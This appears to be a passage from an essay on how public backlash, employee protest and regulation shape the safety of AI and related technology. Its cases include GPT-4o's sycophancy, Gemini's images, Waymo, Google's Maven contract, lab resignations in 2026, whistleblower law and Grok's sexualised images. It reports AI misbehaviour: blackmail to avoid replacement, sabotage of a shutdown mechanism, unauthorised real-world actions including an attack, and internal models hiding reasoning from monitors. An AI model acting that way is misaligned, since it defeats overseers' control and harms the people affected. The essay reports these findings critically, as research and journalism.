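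GPT-4o, the model the protesters were asking for, was more flattering than GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measurements. It gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time on prompts the company had written to provoke flattery, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5.

Not all of the protesters wanted flattery, however. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both, so roughly two-thirds did neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned what GPT-4o was like to use, and another 15% OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust the company. People who had spent months fitting the model into their work had a reasonable complaint when OpenAI removed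 it without warning.

Users' attachment to a chatbot may itself be a risk. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model that is good at emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its withdrawal. If that is right, the same trait that makes a chatbot dangerous to some users can also lead them to defend it and press the company to keep it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said the protest had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in spring 2025, that would be about half a million people.

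GPT-4o remained available to programmers who build OpenAI's models into their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already making their own versions. Retiring the model therefore displaced some of its use, though probably on a small scale. A home-made version would presumably lack protections that OpenAI builds into the ChatGPT app, such as its system for guessing which users are under 18.

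### The version that drew no protest

The gravest allegations about GPT-4o concern suicides, not the April update. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the chatbot repeatedly directed him to sources of help. In November 2025, the lawyers in seven more suits, four of them over suicides, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

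These are allegations, and a few lawsuits cannot establish how often a model with hundreds of millions of users causes such harm. But if the allegations are true, the rollback returned people to a model that was already dangerous to some of them. The public complaints died down because the flattery no longer sounded ridiculous.

Milder flattery is common, and people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more.

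Newer models may flatter less than those of 2025, but the participants' preference for flattery is the more lasting problem. Any company that trains on users' approval can repeat OpenAI's mistake, and users who enjoy being flattered won't complain.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini failed in a way that anyone could see. In February 2024, three weeks after Google let it generate pictures of people, users posted its images of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white.

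Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities for requests such as football players, but had not allowed for requests where that variety would be false, such as historical scenes. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing results again.

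Most of the anger over Google's Gemini image tool was political. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, the *New York Post* put the story on its cover and Republicans in the House of Representatives joined the criticism.

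There was a real underlying fault, because software that quietly alters people's requests can mislead them. But few people would have mistaken an image of a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform for a historical photograph, and there seem to be no reports of anyone being harmed.

Google turned off all pictures of people for six months. It restored them in late August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying subscribers, but still blocked realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Those limits guard against fakes and abuse, which the critics had not complained about. Google does not appear to have published the tests that Raghavan promised.

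That November, after Gemini told a student to die, Google kept the chatbot running and said it had acted to prevent similar replies. The two decisions are not strictly comparable, because Google could do without pictures of people more easily than without its chatbot. Still, the company switched off a feature over a false picture but not over a message that might have pushed someone towards suicide.

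### Claude Opus 4 and the price of disclosure

Anthropic drew anger in May 2025 over a danger that it had found and reported itself. When it released Claude Opus 4, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In some tests, researchers put the model in a scenario where its user was doing something gravely wrong, let it run commands on a computer, and told it to "take initiative". The model frequently locked the user out of systems or sent mass emails to the press and the police.

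Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described this on X in a post that sounded as if it applied to ordinary use. VentureBeat, which at first wrongly called the behaviour a feature, reported some of the replies. One founder wrote, "HAVE YOU LOST YOUR MINDS?" Another said he would never give the model access to his computer, and a researcher wrote that the episode made him root a bit more for OpenAI. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

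The critics were worried about a real risk. A model that can send emails might report an innocent person because it misread a spreadsheet, and the system card warned that the behaviour could misfire. But the card also stated that earlier Claude models did the same thing, though less readily, and those models had not caused a similar uproar.

Other companies' models also behaved badly in such tests. In another of the card's tests, Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. In June 2025 Anthropic ran a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Some other models did so far less often. In May, the public had blamed Anthropic, the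 only company that had run the test and published the result.

If the public punishes companies for publishing bad findings, they have a reason to look for fewer problems or keep quiet about them. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought Anthropic's openness would probably make other companies less forthcoming. Google had already published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic's full report with practices like these. Both cases came before the reaction to Claude Opus 4, so it cannot have caused them, though fear of a similar reaction might have.

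Goldman also gave a counterargument, that hiding test results breeds mistrust when they come out. Whether that deters a company depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose a company loses one unit of reputation if it publishes a bad result, and five if it hides the result and is exposed. Hiding the result then does less damage on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five.

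The chance of exposure is high for some findings, because outsiders can test any model they can buy access to. In the same month as Anthropic's report, Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The chance is much lower for a model that a company uses only internally.

A company can lose far more than five times as much by being caught hiding a problem as by admitting it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

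Anthropic, at least, has kept publishing its findings. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July on simulations in which Claude warned that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety test. When a fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the warning, Claude helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic described this as "clear misaligned behaviour". Anthropic's reputation rests on safety research, so it has more to gain from publishing than most of its rivals, and nobody knows how many findings other companies decided not to publish.

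### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, public anger can be compared with a count of crashes that caused injuries. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, or 82% fewer. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

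Waymo estimated the figure for human drivers from police records, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raised the figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would be about 74%.

The best outside check comes from IIHS, the insurers' crash-testing institute. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with the federal government. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 736 crashes, and they kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

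| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| All crashes worth reporting to the police | Not part of the headline figures | 68% fewer |
| How it dealt with crashes that people don't report | Raised the human rate | Left out minor Waymo crashes |
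| Source of the mileage | Waymo | Waymo |

The two methods produce nearly the same result for injuries, although IIHS's result is based on only 64 driverless crashes of all kinds. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

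The figures also have gaps. Quartz (2026) noted analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's whole mileage, too few to compare death rates. Waymo's analysis also leaves out freeways, where the most recent trouble has been. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

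The public is much warier of self-driving cars than you would expect from the crash figures. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. That October, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop. Residents built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting counties vote on whether to allow driverless cars. Human drivers kill roughly 39,000 people a year in the United States without a similar reaction.

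People have reasons besides safety to oppose driverless cars, including the threat to jobs. In Boston, the Teamsters union backed a proposal to require a human safety operator in every driverless car. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a Minnesota truck driver could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway and taking his job. But if opposition for any reason keeps driverless cars out of a city, and people drive the same miles themselves, Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles.

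Distrust may also have helped make the cars safe. A company has good reason to expand slowly and publish its data if it believes one bad crash would end its business, as happened to Cruise. Nobody can tell how much of Waymo's safety record is due to that pressure, because no comparable company has operated without it.

### What people say they fear

Polls from 2026 cover AI in general, so they give a broader picture of public worry than arguments over single products. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data and found more people negative than positive in all five. He left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, since their results can be badly skewed. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a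 ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

The wording of a question matters, as Roser points out, and many people choose a middle answer if they can. American opinion is also unusual. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Most Americans worry about the most extreme danger. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Later that month, an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about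 as many said the same of protecting workers.

The public does not ignore the largest risks. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and people worried about future systems have no product to return or screenshot to post. In that respect, the risks of future systems resemble the hidden harms that a company under pressure has little reason to work on. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one American in four uses chatbots daily, even though majorities think AI is advancing too quickly.

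Some worries about AI do have a local target. In a poll for Politico, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In the same poll, 37% favoured a new data centre nearby, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill and 12% if it added $50. Residents can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting, and their anger may well change where companies build, but it would not make the models that run there safer.

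## What employees can change that the public cannot

Many of the systems that people fear most are not yet available outside the companies. Employees work with those systems every day and often know which customers have signed contracts. Experienced engineers are also harder to replace than subscribers. Staff protest might therefore address hidden harms that public anger misses. It doesn't always work. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police for two years after its staff objected.

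### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video because analysts could not watch it all. Google supplied software that picked out vehicles and other objects. Most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018, and the public learned of it from Gizmodo that March. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Critics inside the company replied that finding a target is part of attacking it.

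More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Within a week Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

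The promise had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Project Maven continued without Google. The data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Because the programme and the new supplier are both known, this is unusually clear evidence that the protest moved the work to another company without stopping the military from having the system. Some of those who signed may have wanted only to keep their own work out of it, and for them the protest succeeded.

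Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead AI development in a global competition. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out any category of product. Google had adopted the list voluntarily, and no outsider could enforce it.

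Staff had less influence by 2024. Since 2021, Google and Amazon had held a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus. When employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, according to *Time*, but it did not. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

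In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. At about the same time, the technology publication The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for such work.

Nearly 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed the 2018 letter, compared with about 0.3% of roughly 190,000 in 2026. This comparison overstates the decline because the 2018 letter collected signatures for weeks. Still, Google gave in to the employees in 2018 but not in 2026. Classified work also weakens the advantage staff have over the public, because few employees can see how the customer uses the software.

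### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after months of staff protest over its work for Israel, Microsoft said reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian*, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources in the company and Israeli intelligence.

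Microsoft opened a second review. Current and former employees set up a protest camp at its headquarters, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

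Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, although the protesters had wanted it to end all of that work. The decision still went further than an apology or a new policy, because a customer lost services it was using.

It is less clear what happened to the recordings. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance project but did not end it.

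Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data because of its privacy commitments. He credited the *Guardian* with information that Microsoft could not get itself. Most of the company's staff could not have known what the unit was storing either. The protesters kept attention on the issue for more than a year, but the leak showed what the unit was doing. Nobody can say whether Microsoft would have acted on the leak without the protests.

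### The resignations of 2026

Staff at Google and Microsoft objected to their companies' customers, while staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 objected to the models themselves, including some unreleased ones.

That summer, models that both companies were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

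In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after about three years at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did, but were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they trusted no rival to do it responsibly.

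Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

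Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but he had little to gain by making it up, especially when his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. His post also made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was more specific. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models get more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

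Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

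Robinson's objection applies to backlash as well as to OpenAI. Both correct a product after it has failed, which works if the failure is small enough to recover from. OpenAI could undo ChatGPT's flattery by returning everyone to the old version within days, but losing control of a very capable model might not be recoverable.

### What changed at Anthropic and OpenAI

The order of events in 2026 matters, because both companies had started to act before the resignations.

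| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,300 employees sign the letter on slowing down |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model significantly more powerful than any it has released |
| By 1 September | Anthropic has paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions |
| Early September | Coxon resigns |
| About 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace |
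| Late September | OpenAI shelves the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fails its safety tests |
| 3 October | Robinson publishes his essay |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next model |

Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic's first pause came about a week before Coxon's post, so his resignation cannot have caused it. OpenAI also shelved its launch before Robinson's essay appeared, though he may have been making the same arguments inside the company for months. Nolan wrote that the companies paused training partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. But OpenAI started training its more powerful model a month after that letter.

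Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within a week of Coxon's post. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that the industry must slow how fast models improve. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, responded favourably. The timing suggests that the resignation at least affected when the essay came out. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the danger surged that week.

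The essay could also have been good for business. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. He asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The clearest changes in practice came at the end of November. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety projects from teams that make models more capable, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also held back some releases while it improved its filters against misuse,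 and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

These steps deal with harm that outsiders could not have seen. No customer would have known that Anthropic's engineers were using an inadequately monitored model. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether a company enlarged its safety effort or only redirected it. Anthropic seems to have enlarged its effort by moving people from capabilities research to safety work, so it didn't have to neglect one safety problem to work on another.

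It is less clear that staff protest caused the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Voters had also just elected a Congress that was likely to regulate AI. The July letter, the summer's incidents and the election all added pressure to delay, and no one outside Anthropic can separate their effects.

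The changes may not last, either. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its progress is good enough. By September it had removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), much as Google had removed its promise about weapons.

Some insiders want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a company never releases such a model, the public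 avoids some risks but cannot test the model or complain about it, which would make staff even more important.

### Should worried staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, the method behind current AI, published an open letter on 8 October urging people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. For years he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he thinks people inside the companies may be doing the same.

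Bengio concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He was recruiting people for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and Canada and Germany had just promised it more than $200 million.

The usual reply is that each departure leaves one fewer person inside who would object. The company hires someone less worried, and the next objection to a launch is easier to overrule. In Hirschman's terms, the danger of exit is that it removes the people most likely to use their voice. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead moved to an AI company, Anthropic, in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design Claude's character, which he could hardly have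 done from outside.

The reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses someone whose job was to find problems. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure removed a potential critic but also slightly reduced the work that worried him.

There is little evidence for either staying or leaving, though OpenAI offers some support for staying. The two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligence left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team within days. By October 2026, Robinson could describe himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Much of that is due to rapid hiring, but it means few people there remember what the company promised before ChatGPT.

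Staying to push for change also has a poor record. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese summary of the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), reports that staff described leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did not. People who left for that reason are the most likely to say so, and colleagues who won an argument internally would rarely be free to talk about it.

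Anthropic's founding can be cited as evidence for or against the idea that employees make AI safer by leaving. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed about its direction, and started the company. Anthropic has published a lot of safety research, but it also became OpenAI's strongest competitor, and their competition is part of the race that Coxon and Bengio complain about.

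The events of September suggest that employees who leave and employees who stay can help each other. Coxon's resignation got the public's attention, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm what he wrote because they still worked at Anthropic. Otherwise, the company could have treated him as one unhappy employee. Hubinger and Marks, in turn, might never have posted without him.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that there would be no political will to slow down while outsiders could see so little. He also noted that companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking competition law. He wanted companies to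 report near misses as well as incidents, and to let outsiders check whether they followed their own safety rules.

In 2026, outside reviewers with inside access granted by companies found gaps that the public could not have seen. By the end of November, Anthropic had placed evaluators from METR and other organisations inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Such evaluators do not depend on the company for promotion, and unlike most former employees, they can see current models. But Anthropic decided to let them in and can presumably ask them to leave.

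### What lets staff speak

Employees who speak out about their concerns may risk losing their jobs and shares, and being sued. For years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. Within a week of Vox reporting on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and would remove the clause from its exit paperwork. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had used some similar agreements and said it would not enforce them either.

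In this case, public anger fixed a hidden problem. The agreements harmed nobody directly, but they kept the public from hearing about things that might. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, only a threat it had apparently never carried out. Shares can still discourage criticism without any agreement, because someone who owns many of them loses money if their criticism lowers the price.

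California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report serious risks at AI companies. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest developers. These companies may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the bill or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

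The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter.

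The law would have done little for the people who resigned in 2026. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably did not. It also protects reports to officials and managers, but not posts on X or essays in *The Atlantic*. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees but mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and most of what Coxon and Robinson described was probably legal.

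European law goes further. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The disclosure must still concern a breach, so the directive would not protect a researcher who only thinks the company is moving too fast.

Companies can also punish employees for disclosures that no law protects. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has connected the dismissals to Robinson's resignation, and the company may have had good reason, since leaked details of a powerful model could help someone steal or misuse it. But keeping such details secret also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a careless leak from a justified warning.

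Reports made through California's official channels are confidential, so the public cannot yet tell whether employees are using them. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year, which should at least show how many employees reported a danger.

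## When backlash becomes a binding rule

IBM interpreted its own promise to allow a British government contract, and Google deleted its promise about weapons. Courts and regulators can enforce their orders, so backlash may make products safer mainly by prompting them to act. If so, lasting changes should follow official action more often than they follow initial criticism.

### Rite Aid's cameras

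The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with photographs, often blurred stills from security cameras, of people staff suspected of theft, and alerted employees to matches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, later described the results in a complaint. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single person, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Employees followed and searched innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl.

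In July 2020, after Reuters sent Rite Aid the findings of an investigation, the company said it had turned off its facial recognition cameras. It mentioned that large technology companies were rethinking the technology, which suggests that the previous month's halts influenced at least one buyer.

The FTC did not act until December 2023, too late to stop the searches, but its order prevented Rite Aid from quietly turning the cameras back on. The company agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them, which no critic had been able to make it do. Rite Aid could be fined for breaking the order. Amazon, by contrast, sets the terms of its own moratorium and can end it at any time.

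The order covered only Rite Aid, so other shops can still install similar systems. It also protected few people, because Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last shops in October 2025.

### Grok

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, which runs inside his social network X. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

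Musk at first responded by posting pictures of himself in a bikini. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 9 January Grok told users that only paying subscribers could use its image tool (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, 2026). This changed who could make the pictures but not what Grok would draw.

Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Lawfare counted two weeks between the start of the controversy and these limits. Official action probably mattered more than public anger here, because the limits came within days of the blocks and investigations, though X did not say why it made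 the change.

The limits had large gaps. They reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, chance could explain the drop. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI could have built a chatbot that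 refused them too.

The reporters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing large numbers of sexualised pictures. X had therefore dealt with the public images, while the private tool still produced such pictures in most cases. The third view predicts this pattern.

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, thought regulators were too slow. It sent xAI and X a formal demand on 4 February and then took them to court. xAI's lawyers said strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January. But on 9 March, the same day the companies wrote to deny that any problem remained, Offlimits used one photograph to make a sexualised video of a real person. The judges found this raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards. They also noticed that xAI argued both that Grok could no longer produce images of child abuse and that nobody could guarantee this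 completely.

On 26 March, 50 days after the demand, the court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their consent. The judges rejected xAI's argument that responsibility lay with the users who typed the requests, because xAI controls what Grok can do. The penalty is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to Offlimits (2026), so it would reach that limit after 100 days. Offlimits reads the order as applying worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

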